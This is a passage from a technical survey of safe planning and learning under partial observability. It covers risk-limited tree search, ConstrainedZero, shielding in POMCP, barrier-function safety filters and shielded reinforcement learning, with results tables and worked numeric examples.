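| Maze, 1,136 states | 0.1 | 0.649 | 0.001 | 145 million | 46 million |
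| Random walk, 50 states | 0.05 | 0.234 | 0.035 | 78 million | 23 million |
| Random walk, 200 states | 0.05 | timed out | 0.007 | – | 105 million |
| Maze, 6.6 million states | 0.1 | timed out | 0.062 | – | 123 million |

The second row shows that a guarantee that assumes unlimited time may mean little in practice. Under a risk limit of 10%, RAMCP failed in 65% of runs, and it still failed in 41% with five times as many simulations per decision. RAlph had no guarantee, but it stayed within the limit in every test that Brázdil and colleagues reported.

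RAlph also found a zero-risk solution to a small maze. The robot could reach the gold only by passing a trap, and any deliberate move in that direction might push it in. Because its movements were slightly random, the robot could circle until a random movement carried it past the trap. RAlph needed some parameter tuning to find this policy.

However, RAlph's way of updating the limit can let the total risk exceed the original limit. RAlph calculates the new limit for each branch as if the agent would take the lowest possible risk in the other branches. This is correct when the risk in the other branches is known. For example, if the limit is 0.6 and an action is fatal half the time, an agent that survives can take a later risk of at most 0.2, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The calculation can be wrong when the other branches also contain choices, because the agent may take more risk there.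 In the earlier example with a limit of 0.5 and an optional fatal action on both the left and the right, the new limit is 0.5/0.5 = 1 on either side, so the agent may die in every run. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues fails in the same way.

### Putting a price on risk

Another approach avoids the linear program by using a Lagrangian tree search, which weights cost by a multiplier λ, as described earlier for constrained POMDPs, and adjusts λ during the search. Lee and colleagues' C-POMCP (2018) is one example.

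Suppose each listen at the doors carries a penalty of 1 and a disaster carries a penalty of λ. When λ is between about 2.9 and 14.1, the best plan opens a door after one report, with a risk of 0.15. When λ is between 14.1 and about 63, the best plan waits until one side leads by two reports, with a risk of 0.030. To reach a risk of 0.05, the search has to settle at λ = 14.1, where the two plans are equally good, and mix them in the right proportion. If λ is still moving up and down when time runs out, the agent may follow the riskier plan.

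This kind of search meets its limit only as the number of simulations approaches infinity, and the limit is on expected cost. After a finite search, the planner has an estimate of that cost that may be too high or too low, whereas RAMCP would have an upper bound.

### ConstrainedZero: learning to estimate failure

C-POMCP and similar planners estimate costs by running simulations, which takes a lot of computation when every step requires a belief update. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate the probability of failure directly from the belief. The network receives a summary of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation, and outputs the expected reward, a suggested probability for each action and the probability of failure.

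Training alternates between planning and learning. The planner simulates many runs using the current network, and the learner labels each step 1 if the run failed at that step or later and 0 otherwise. The learner then trains the network to predict these labels, along with the rewards and the planner's choices. The method builds on BetaZero, an earlier planner whose network predicts only the rewards and the planner's choices. BetaZero discourages failure with a penalty in the reward.

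During planning, the network supplies a failure estimate p′ for each new belief at the edge of the tree. If the step leading there has an immediate failure probability of p, the planner passes back

p + δ × (1 − p) × p′

With δ = 1, this is the recursion for execution risk along one simulated path. A smaller δ gives later failures less weight and so understates the risk. F is the average of the results over all the planner's visits to an action.

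Moss and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent. With δ = 1, the formula is exact even without that assumption, as long as p′ is the risk for an agent that has survived the step. If p′ is computed from a belief that ignores survival, the estimate can be too high, as with the rotten bridge, or too low. It is too low if the agent has to cross two bridges and one is certain to collapse, but the agent doesn't know which. The true risk is 1, but treating the crossings as independent gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

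The simplest rule would be to allow only actions whose F is at most the limit Δ₀. But F is a rough estimate, especially early in the search, and sometimes no action would pass. ConstrainedZero therefore keeps a separate threshold for each belief in the tree. It starts at Δ₀ and changes each time the planner updates an estimate:

- if F is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀);
- otherwise, it falls by ηΔ₀.

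The planner then moves the threshold, if necessary, into the range of F values for the actions it has tried, so at least one action always passes. It chooses an action using the higher of this threshold and Δ₀.

This rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that adjusts a threshold until estimates exceed it at a chosen rate. With Δ₀ = 0.01, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall, so the two balance when 1% of the estimates exceed the threshold. This 1% refers to estimates made during planning and doesn't imply that 1% of real runs will fail. If every available action has an estimated risk of 0.3, the threshold rises to at least 0.3 and the agent takes one of them. Δ₀ is therefore better understood as a target than a limit. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold may make safety deviate from the desired level when the planner relies on approximations.

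They tested the planner on three tasks. In LightDark, an agent on a line must stop at the origin, and stopping anywhere else is a failure. The agent can locate itself accurately only near a light some distance away from the origin. In the second task, an aircraft must avoid a near collision with as few alerts and reversals as possible. In the third, an agent decides where to drill and how fast to inject carbon dioxide underground, and any leak is a failure. The table gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average return.

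| Planner | LightDark (target 0.01) | Aircraft (target 0.01) | Carbon storage (target 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
| Tree search without the network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Network's suggested action, no search | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |

The second row is surprising because a fixed threshold sounds safer than one that can rise. A possible explanation is that the planner multiplies an action's score by zero if the action exceeds the threshold. When every action exceeds it, all the scores are zero and can't guide the search. The last row shows that most of the performance comes from training, and that search at decision time adds a little return.

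On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also ran BetaZero with failure penalties from 10 to 1,000. They had to try a range of penalties to find ones that worked well, and ConstrainedZero had higher returns at the same level of safety. ConstrainedZero also has a setting to tune, the step size η. Larger values made the threshold rise faster, which increased both returns and risk, so they set η to 0.00001.

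With only 100 runs per task, the failure rates are not precise enough to confirm that the planner met its targets. Even the aircraft planner, which had no near collisions, could have a true failure rate of almost 3%.

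## Removing unsafe actions during tree search

A planner can also test actions for safety while it searches and remove the ones that fail, so that it compares only those that pass. This is simpler than managing a risk budget. How well it works depends on where in the tree the planner applies the test and what it does with earlier simulations that used a removed action.

### The four phases of POMCP

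Most of these methods extend POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning), the planner of Silver and Veness. Each history h in its tree has a visit count N(h), an average return V(h) and a collection of particles, which are sampled states that together approximate the belief. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, divide the search into four phases, which the planner repeats many times before each real action:

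1. **Selection.** The planner draws a state at random from the particles at the current history.
2. **Expansion.** When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the planner adds a branch for every action.
3. **Simulation.** Inside the tree, the planner picks the action with the highest V(ha) + c√(log N(h) / N(ha)), where ha is the history h followed by action a. The second term favors actions it has rarely tried. Beyond the edge, it follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. After each action, a simulator returns a new state, an observation and a reward, and the planner stores the state as a particle at the matching history.
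4. **Backpropagation.** The planner updates the counts and averages along the path back to the root.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return.

Maximizing average reward doesn't rule out dangerous actions, because a disaster only lowers the average. In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a 6 × 6 grid to reach a flag, which earns a reward of 1,000. Each move reduces the reward by 1 and hitting an obstacle reduces it by 5, so a planner that maximizes reward will drive the robot through an obstacle if that saves more than five moves.

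### Pruning with a precomputed winning region

Sheng and colleagues use the iterative method of Junges and colleagues to compute a winning region before the agent starts. They then compare two ways of using the region in POMCP.

The first, "prior pruning", tests only the actions available at the root. The planner runs every particle through the simulator for each action, groups the resulting states by observation and checks whether each group is in the winning region. In the grid, a move covers one cell with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2. If the robot may be in the second or third cell of the top row and the fifth contains an obstacle, moving east could cause a collision, so the planner removes that action before the search begins.

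The second method, "on-the-fly backtracking", tests every simulated step. The planner adds each new state to the set of particles for the history the simulation has reached. If the enlarged set is not in the winning region, the planner deletes the action that led to it.

An action can pass this test early in the search and fail later, as more particles arrive. If the winning region is maximal, a failure is conclusive. A policy that wins from a set of states also wins from every subset, so if the particles found so far form a losing set, the full support must be losing too. A pass can be wrong if there are too few particles. With ten particles in the third cell and one simulated move for each, the chance that none overshoots is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. If none does, the planner wrongly allows the move east. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that prior pruning needs enough particles to be safe, and they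 start with 10,000.

Testing only at the root also distorts the estimated returns. Suppose one corridor leads to the target in ten moves. A second leads to a junction between a dangerous shortcut and a safe detour, which bring the total to six and thirty moves respectively. Entering the second corridor passes the test because a safe route exists. But the simulations use the shortcut, so the second corridor gets a higher estimated return. At the junction, the shield blocks the shortcut and the agent has to take the detour.

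The table compares the two methods with unshielded POMCP. Each figure is an average over ten runs, with 40,000 simulations per decision. The shielded agents never entered an unsafe state.

| Task | States | Unsafe visits without shield | Return: no shield | Return: root test | Return: test at every step | Seconds per decision, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 | 0.13; 0.18; 0.28 |
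| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −260 | 761 | 1.19; 1.41; 0.81 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 | 1.54; 1.15; 0.62 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | 407 | 1,092 | 0.54; 0.99; 0.73 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 | 0.87; 1.33; 1.40 |

Ten runs without a violation are weak evidence of safety by themselves, since an agent that fails in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten without failing about 6% of the time. The assurance comes mainly from the winning region. The collision penalties were also small, so the unshielded planner gained little by avoiding collisions.

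Testing every step roughly doubled the time per decision in the Obstacle task, so Sheng and colleagues seem too generous in calling the extra running time negligible. In the Refuel tasks, however, this testing made the search faster by removing branches.

The negative returns suggest that the agents with only a root test usually stayed safe but did not reach the target, which was worth 1,000. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest can get stuck inside the winning region.

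These results use "factored" shields. Sheng and colleagues developed them because computing a single winning region took more than an hour for three of the nine models they tested. As in the later method of Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, the designer divides the model into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and each part has its own winning region. The algorithm works outward from the part that contains the target until no region changes.

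The combined region can be smaller than the one for the whole model. In one example, the only safe way out of a cell is to step back into the previous room and re-enter at a different cell. The algorithm misses this route because it needs each room's region to establish the other's.

### Deleting an action after an unsafe sample

If positions, movements and sensor readings vary continuously, a planner can't precompute a list of belief supports. Zhitnikov and Indelman instead test each new belief as the search samples it. They require the probability that the current state is safe to meet a minimum, called the safety level here. A risk of at most 0.05 corresponds to a safety level of 0.95.

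An action is dangerous if it leads to a sampled belief that fails this test. An action is safe if every belief sampled after it passes, provided the agent keeps taking safe actions. The planner deletes dangerous actions immediately, so the tree contains only safe ones whenever the search stops.

The planner tests the belief twice, once after the action but before the observation, and again after the observation. The first test matters because the search samples only some of the possible observations. Suppose the agent at the two doors has heard one report and considers opening a door, which would reveal where the hazard is. Before the observation, the probability of safety is 0.85, so the action fails a safety level of 0.95. After the observation, the probability of safety is either 1 or 0. If a planner tested only these later beliefs and sampled three outcomes, all three would be harmless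 with probability 0.85³ ≈ 0.61, in which case it would keep the action.

The test before the observation works because the probability of safety at that point is the average over all the observations that may follow. If the average is below the required level, at least one observation must lead to a belief that fails. But the average can meet the required level even when some observations lead to beliefs that fail, so the planner needs both tests.

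### Correcting the counts and averages

Deleting a branch doesn't remove its effect on the rest of the tree, because the planner has already included its returns in the average return of every action above it.

Suppose the search has visited history h 100 times. It took action a 60 times, with an average return of 10, and action b 40 times, with an average return of 2, so V(h) is 6.8. The search then finds that a is dangerous. If S(h) is the sum of the returns recorded at h, the planner makes these corrections:

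N(h) ← N(h) − N(ha)

S(h) ← S(h) − N(ha) × V(ha)

The count falls to 40 and the sum falls from 680 to 80, so V(h) becomes 2. The planner then subtracts h's old contribution from the action above it, adds the new one, and repeats this up to the root.

Suppose the action above h has no immediate reward and has also led 100 times to another observation, with an average return of 3. Its average return was (680 + 300)/200 = 4.9, and the correction lowers it to (80 + 300)/140 ≈ 2.7. If the planner compares this action with an alternative worth 4, the old average would make it wrongly choose this action because of a reward the agent could earn only by acting dangerously. The old counts would also distort the exploration rule, which depends on how often the planner has tried each action.

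The corrected average is still not quite right. It should be 2.5 if the two observations are equally likely, but h now accounts for only 40 of the 140 visits. Further simulations can restore the balance, and the version of the algorithm with a convergence proof always continues from the least-visited observation.

Running more simulations without corrections doesn't reliably solve the problem. When actions are continuous and the planner keeps sampling new ones, it will sample dangerous ones infinitely often, and these can keep distorting the averages.

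Zhitnikov and Indelman demonstrate a related problem with CPFT-DPW, a tree search that penalizes risk instead of deleting dangerous actions. Its estimate for a safe action includes penalties for unsafe actions it tried later in the same simulations, so it favors places where even careless exploration would be harmless. They compared it with a planner that deletes dangerous actions, in a task with a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot never entered the forbidden area in 70 runs with either planner, but with CPFT-DPW it moved as far from that area as it could and never reached the goal. Its final mean squared distance from the goal was 830 with CPFT-DPW and 57 with the other planner.

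The second comparison allowed only 15 simulations per decision. An agent on a line started with an uncertain position and had to reach a small target area between a cliff and a pit. CPFT-DPW had 16 accidents in 70 runs, and the pruning planner had none. The pruning planner had a lower average return (−115 compared with −76), although the paper's abstract claims that it constantly finds better actions.

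### What holds in the tree and what holds outside it

Whenever the search stops, every belief in the current tree is guaranteed to have passed the test. The guarantee doesn't cover observations that the search hasn't sampled. Zhitnikov and Indelman measured the difference in a task where a robot pushes a puck into a goal without either touching a dangerous edge. The table shows results from 20 runs per setting, with 1,500 simulations per decision.

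| Safety level | Test before the observation | Runs without an accident | Puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | no | 30% | 90% |
| 1.0 | yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1.0 | no | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, every belief in the search tree was completely safe according to its particles, yet four out of five runs ended in an accident. Adding the test before the observation eliminated the accidents, but the puck never reached the goal.

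The belief is also only an approximation. The planner used 500 particles, and even if these were independent samples and all of them were safe, the true risk at that step could still be about 0.006. Particles can also miss rare states.

The safety level applies to each step separately, so the risk can build up over a run. In a navigation task with a safety level of 0.8, the robot collided in 18 of 50 runs of up to 20 steps.

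In this task, the planner discarded particles in unsafe states before simulating the next step, because a robot that is still working must have survived so far. When the planner kept those particles, the search eventually deleted every action, including staying still, because particles inside an obstacle remained there.

Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that the estimated returns converge to those of the best policy that meets their constraint. The proof assumes bounded rewards and ignores random errors in the particle approximation. The method also needs a limit on how far the robot can move in one step. If the motion noise had no limit, every action would eventually produce a sample with the robot inside an obstacle, and the planner would delete all the actions.

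### Filtering actions with a barrier function

A tree search needs time to look ahead, but a moving robot may need to correct its course many times a second. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) therefore uses separate controllers for reaching the target, reducing uncertainty and staying safe. The first two propose an action, and the third, a safety filter, changes it only as much as safety requires.

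The filter uses a barrier function. Let m(x) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in the avoid set. One suitable barrier function is B(x) = 1/m(x), which grows without limit as the robot approaches the avoid set. The filter allows an action only if the expected rate of increase of B is at most α(m(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If the robot can observe its state and always obeys this rule, it stays safe with probability one.

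In one of their test problems, a robot moves along a line with velocity u and must stay below position 10, so m = 10 − x. The motion noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per square root of a second. With the simple choice α(m) = m, the rule becomes

u ≤ m³ − 0.0001/m

The robot may approach the boundary at a speed of about 8 when the margin is 2, and at about 1 when the margin is 1. At a margin of 0.1 the limit is zero, and at smaller margins the robot must back away. The limit is a linear constraint on u, so a computer can find the nearest allowed action very quickly.

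When the state is hidden, the filter applies the rule to the particles. If the risk limit between two measurements is δ̄, it sorts the N particles by the smallest margin each has had since the last measurement and keeps the safest (N + 1)(1 − δ̄), rounded up. The action must satisfy the rule for every particle kept. With 8,000 particles and a limit of 0.01, the filter checks the action against 7,921 particles and ignores the 79 with the smallest margins.

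The justification comes from conformal prediction. If the true state and the particles are independent draws from the same distribution, the true state is equally likely to have any rank among them. The true state is therefore at least as safe as the last protected particle with probability at least 1 − δ̄.

Over M intervals between measurements, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to (1 − δ̄)ᴹ. In one test, the robot could find its position only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues set δ̄ to 0.1 because otherwise the robot would not have moved from its initial, very uncertain position. With 50 measurements in a run, the guaranteed probability is only about 0.005. The robot stayed safe in 97% of runs with the better settings, so the guarantee is a poor predictor of its performance.

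The proof also assumes that some action always satisfies the constraints and that a measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. The second assumption is strong, because a measurement that gives more weight to the particles in danger can suddenly turn a small ignored risk into a large one. Vahs and colleagues report that they never observed this in their experiments.

### Results against constrained tree search

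The controller that reduces uncertainty uses a Lyapunov function, whose value should keep falling until the uncertainty about the robot's position is low enough. Vahs and colleagues train this function by reinforcement learning. At each measurement, the controller picks the action that stays closest to the direct route to the target while still making the value fall fast enough on average.

They compared the full system with CPFT-DPW and a similar planner, CPOMCPOW. In the light-dark task, the robot on the line can measure its position most accurately right beside the avoid set. In the antenna task, it moves in two dimensions and measures only its distance from an antenna. The table gives the shares of 100 runs that reached the target, that stayed safe, and that did both.

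| Controller | Light-dark: reached; safe; both | Antenna: reached; safe; both |
|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, 0.1 s steps | 0.52; 0.86; 0.47 | 0.00; 1.00; 0.00 |
| CPFT-DPW, 0.1 s steps | 0.66; 0.79; 0.56 | 0.00; 0.99; 0.00 |
| CPFT-DPW, 1 s steps | 0.90; 0.35; 0.35 | – |
| Direct route with filter | 0.51; 1.00; 0.51 | 0.05; 0.98; 0.05 |
| Direct route and uncertainty reduction, no filter | 1.00; 0.03; 0.03 | 0.97; 0.41; 0.40 |
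| Full system | 0.99; 1.00; 0.99 | 0.95; 0.98; 0.95 |

Longer planning steps let CPFT-DPW look further ahead and reach the target more often, but made it react too slowly to stay safe. This supports running the safety filter faster than the rest of the system.

The comparison isn't like for like, because the tree searches limited an expected cost instead of a probability and had no controller trained in advance to reduce uncertainty. Vahs and colleagues also didn't test the pruning planner of Zhitnikov and Indelman, which would have been a closer comparison.

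The filter can also leave the robot stuck. In one run of the wall-bumping task, the belief split into two clusters, and every move toward the target would have taken one of them through the avoid set. The robot stayed still until Vahs and colleagues added a rule that switches to the most informative direction after a second without progress. The rule got the robot moving again in that run, but they offer no guarantee that it always will.

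They also ran the system on a floating platform that locates itself by bumping into walls. The filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles, and the platform reached its target in the runs they describe. They don't report a failure rate for the hardware.

### Which method suits which problem

A precomputed winning region suits discrete problems in which the designer knows every possible transition and wants to accept no risk. Computing the region may take anywhere from seconds to more than an hour, but this happens before the agent starts. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, each decision then took about 0.1 to 1.4 seconds. If the region is available, testing every simulated step generally seems better than testing only at the root. The method doesn't help with the two doors because it would block both.

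Pruning after an unsafe sample is more suitable when actions or observations are continuous and the designer has a simulator but no complete list of transitions. The planner still needs to know how likely each observation is in each state to update the belief. Extra time helps because the search can test more of the observations that may follow. If the agent has minutes for each decision, a planner with a risk budget, which can limit the risk of the whole run, may also be practical.

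Barrier functions suit vehicles and robots that must react within milliseconds. They require a smooth description of the avoid set and equations of motion that are linear in the control input. The filter can't detect a trap several decisions ahead, and it can't help when a single discrete action determines the outcome, as at the doors. But it can check actions proposed by any controller, so a designer could combine it with a slower tree search that plans further ahead.

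## Training a learner behind a shield

The planners described so far search in a model or a simulator. A learner often has neither, so it must act in the real environment to find out what earns reward. Carr and colleagues (2023) trained neural-network policies under partial observability without any safety violations.

### The training loop

The method places two components between the learner and the environment. A state estimator keeps track of the belief support, and a shield lists the allowed actions for each support in a precomputed winning region. Each step of training goes as follows:

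1. The estimator updates the support from the last action and the new observation.
2. The shield returns the actions it allows for this support.
3. The learner chooses one of these actions.
4. The environment carries it out and returns an observation and a reward.
5. The learner stores the result and uses it, now or at the end of the run, to improve its policy.

In practice, the shield acts as a mask on the learner's output. Suppose the learner's network gives four actions the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the shield blocks the first. The mask sets that probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Nothing else in the learner has to change, so the method works with any algorithm that picks from a list of actions.

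Every policy that obeys the mask stays in the winning region, even the random policy at the start of training. The loop therefore meets the definition of safe exploration with a risk limit of zero. If the learner also keeps trying every allowed action, it reaches the target with probability one.

### What the designer has to know

The designer must know the states, the possible starting states, the target and avoid sets, and which observations each state can produce. The rewards and the exact probabilities can remain unknown. What the designer must know about the transitions depends on the promise:

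- To promise that the agent avoids disaster and reaches the target, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible in reality.
- To promise only that the agent avoids disaster, the model must contain every real transition, but it may also contain some that never occur.

(One sentence in the paper states the second condition the wrong way round. The formal definition has it as above.)

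If the model includes transitions that the real environment lacks, the shield's guarantee about reaching the target can fail. Suppose the model includes a lift that may arrive and take the agent to the target, but the real lift is permanently out of service. The shield may then let the agent go through a one-way door into the lift lobby, where it will be safe but will wait forever without reaching the target.

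A missing transition is worse. Suppose the agent can see through a window which of the two doors hides the hazard, but can't see the window once it has walked to the doors. The hazard stays where it is in the model but actually changes sides during the walk with probability 0.01. If the agent sees the hazard on the left, the support still contains only that state when the agent reaches the doors. The shield therefore allows the right-hand door, and the agent dies in 1% of runs, or about 50 times in 5,000 training runs.

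Nothing the agent observes on the way contradicts the model. Its observations would reveal the error before the disaster only if the missing transition led to an observation that no state in the support could produce, which would leave the support empty. If the designer adds the transition to the model, both states are possible after every walk and the shield blocks both doors. The starting support is then no longer in the winning region, which is correct because no policy can reach the target here without risk.

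### The 2023 experiments

Carr and colleagues used six grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states, including the Rocks, Refuel, Avoid, Obstacle and Intercept tasks described earlier. In the sixth, Evade, the agent must reach an escape door before a faster robot catches it. The agent sees only a short distance, but can scan the whole grid instead of moving. Carr and colleagues report that computing the shields took 2 to 167 seconds.

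They tested five learning algorithms. Most of the results are for REINFORCE, which plays a whole run and then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. It trained for 5,000 runs in each task. The learner received either the raw observation or the belief support, and trained either with or without a shield, which gives four conditions. (With raw observations and a shield, the shield still used the support but the learner didn't see it.)

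In two further conditions, they removed the shield after the first 1,000 runs, either at once or gradually. The table gives the number of violations by REINFORCE, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one per run.

| Training condition | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
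| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, about 63% of training runs included a violation. The zeros in the second row follow from the theorem, because the shield's model matched the simulator. They confirm that the software works but don't show how the method performs when the model is wrong. The matching figures given earlier, from the 2025 paper on compositional shields by Carr and colleagues, repeat the first two rows, so they aren't independent confirmation.

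Shielded learners also generally learned faster and earned more reward. In Avoid, REINFORCE without a shield settled on staying in a corner out of the patrols' reach, which earned −100, while the best policy earns 991. Giving the learner the belief support also helped, but less than the shield did. In Obstacle, a shielded learner that received only raw observations needed roughly 2,000 runs to learn which situations were valuable, and one that received the belief support needed far fewer.

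A learner that knows the support can still act unsafely. In one Obstacle run, an unshielded learner that received the support could have been in either of two columns. Going south was a good move in one column but could lead to a trap in the other. The learner valued going south at 784 and going west at 733, so it went south, then south again, and hit the trap. The shield would have blocked the move because it considers every state in the support, regardless of the average value.

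### Why a shield can speed up learning

Suppose an agent starts at a junction with three exits. The first leads to a dead end with no danger and no target. The second leads to an area from which the agent always eventually reaches the target. The third leads to an area where the target is closer but there is a small chance of disaster. A learner that starts by choosing at random takes the second exit in only a third of its runs. It may then come to prefer the third exit, because the shorter path brings rewards sooner and the disaster hasn't happened yet.

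The shield blocks the dead end and the dangerous area, so every run goes through the good exit. This matters most when the only reward is at the target, because the learner has nothing to learn from until it gets there. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average, but with the shield it can't crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps.

The shield seems to help mainly by blocking actions, which changes the runs the learner experiences, rather than by providing information. Carr and colleagues tested this in Obstacle by giving an unshielded learner the observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would allow. It still did far worse than a shielded learner that received only the observation.

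Rewarding progress toward the target can also give a learner early feedback. This sped up learning in the first 1,000 runs, but it could lower the final reward and seemed to encourage unshielded learners to take more risks.

### When a shield slows learning or hides better policies

A shield blocks unsafe actions but doesn't show the learner which of the remaining actions lead to reward. In Evade, random actions reach the door in about 1% of runs without a shield and 8% with one, so even a shielded learner must wait a long time for its first reward. The shield also blocks few actions in this task, and those actions rarely cause a collision, so an unshielded learner is seldom punished for taking them and gets almost as much reward as a shielded one.

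A shield can also lower the reward when runs are short. In Refuel, the rover's movements are uncertain, and the shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy, so it may need several attempts to reach the target. When Carr and colleagues ended runs after about 13 steps, the shielded rover never arrived, while an unshielded one risked running out of energy and often succeeded. With longer runs, the shielded rover caught up.

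The learner also gets no experience of the actions the shield blocks. If the shield blocks a useful action because of a transition that never occurs in reality, more training can't correct the mistake. The designer has to find it another way, such as by inspecting the machine.

### Phasing out the shield

Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield after training if it is too strict and entering the avoid set is "unfortunate but not safety-critical". A policy that runs without a shield is also easier to analyse formally. The state estimator is still needed if the policy takes the support as input.

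Removing the shield all at once works badly because the learner has only learned to choose well among the allowed actions. It has never been punished for unsafe actions, so it hasn't learned to avoid them. When the shield is removed gradually, it applies with a probability that falls from 1 to 0. The learner sometimes carries out an unsafe action and receives the penalty, while the shield still stops most of the others. The learner's reward stayed close to that of a learner with a permanent shield, and violations fell to 27 during training and 5 afterwards.

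Those 27 violations would be disasters if the training took place in the real world. Even a shield that is rarely off gives limited protection to a learner that often proposes unsafe actions. If the shield applies at each step with probability 0.99 and the learner proposes ten unsafe actions in a run, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096. Phasing out the shield seems reasonable in a simulator, or where a violation only costs money, but it isn't suitable for an agent that must never enter the avoid set.

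### What later work changed

Some later work makes shields easier to build or apply to larger problems. Splitting a shield into parts, as described earlier, made shielding feasible for larger POMDPs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically from a family of simulated grid worlds and applies the shield as a mask. This should prevent many mismatches between the model and the simulator, but not between the simulator and reality. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers teams of agents, each with its own shield. One of the two shield designs it compares was clearly better at balancing collision avoidance with reaching targets.

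Other methods replace the list of transitions with a learned estimate of danger. The guarantee of *ProSh* depends on the accuracy of this estimate, which is a particular concern early in training, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. They report considerably safer training on simulated navigation tasks, with no loss of task performance. These methods need less prior knowledge, but they don't unconditionally guarantee zero violations.

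### If the possible next states are unknown

In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) argue that no learner can discover the possible transitions for itself, stay perfectly safe while doing so, and also learn to act well in general.

They measure performance by regret. Let V\* be the expected reward per run of the best safe policy, and Vₖ that of the policy the learner uses in run k. The regret over K runs is

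R(K) = (V\* − V₁) + (V\* − V₂) + … + (V\* − Vₖ), with k = K in the last term

Regret is sublinear if R(K)/K approaches zero, which means the learner's average reward approaches that of the best safe policy. If regret is linear, the learner's average reward stays lower by a fixed amount, however long it trains.

Suppose a robot can deliver parcels by the stairs, for a reward of 0.5, or by a ramp, for a reward of 1. In one world the ramp always holds, and in another it sometimes collapses. The robot can't tell which world it is in without using the ramp. If it must be safe in both worlds, it can never use the ramp, so in the world where the ramp always holds it loses 0.5 in reward per run, or 5,000 over 10,000 runs. If it uses the ramp, it violates the safety constraint in the world where the ramp sometimes collapses, even if it gets across.

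Shi and colleagues present this as a short argument, not a numbered theorem. They study fully observed models, but the argument carries over to POMDPs, as does the impossibility theorem for shields. The need for a list of possible transitions is therefore not specific to shields. A list that includes too many transitions can keep a learner safe, but the learner then has linear regret. The argument applies only when any chance of a violation is forbidden, because a learner that may take a small risk can gather evidence about the ramp.

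Shi and colleagues' algorithm achieves sublinear regret, and with high probability it never violates the constraint, provided the possible next states are known. It doesn't know the transition probabilities or which transitions are unsafe, but it receives a noisy safety measurement after each step. Before each run, it works backward from the last step and allows an action only if every possible next state looks safe and has a safe continuation. It also needs a policy already known to be safe to get through the first run.

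The algorithm's regret over K runs grows roughly with √K, so the average loss per run halves when the number of runs quadruples. The proof assumes that safety and the transition probabilities depend linearly on known features, and that similar choices have similar rewards and consequences.

Even with this knowledge, staying safe can increase a learner's regret. Let Δ be the margin by which the known safe policy stays within the limit, after an allowance for variation between possible next states. For runs of H steps, Shi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any safe algorithm has a regret of at least H/(24Δ²) once K is large enough. With H = 10, the bound is about 42 for a margin of 0.1 and 167 for a margin of 0.05. It rises as the margin shrinks because a learner whose only known safe policy is already close to the limit has little room to experiment.

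## Exploring when the probabilities are unknown

Shi and colleagues' learner must never violate its constraint, so it has to know every possible next state in advance. A learner that may take a small risk can work from estimates, provided it allows for their errors. Most methods of this kind follow the same pattern:

1. Start from a policy already known to be safe.
2. Keep every model of the environment that is consistent with the data so far.
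3. Allow a policy only if it meets the safety requirement in the worst of these models.
4. Among the allowed policies, try the one that offers the most reward or information in the best of these models.
5. Discard the models that the new data contradict, and check whether more policies are now allowed.

Researchers call the third step pessimism and the fourth optimism. The two can coexist because underestimating a risk may lead to a failure the learner can't recover from, which is worse than the one poor run that results from overestimating a reward. The pattern fails if every model in the set omits the hazard.

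### Testing the agent's hearing

Suppose the designer of the agent at the two doors doesn't know how reliable its hearing is. A technician puts the hazard in known positions and makes the agent listen 200 times, and 170 reports are correct. The best estimate of the accuracy is 0.85, but less accurate hearing could have had a lucky day. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed average is likely to stray from the true one. With 95% confidence, the accuracy is at least

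170/200 − √(ln 20 / (2 × 200)) ≈ 0.850 − 0.087 ≈ 0.763

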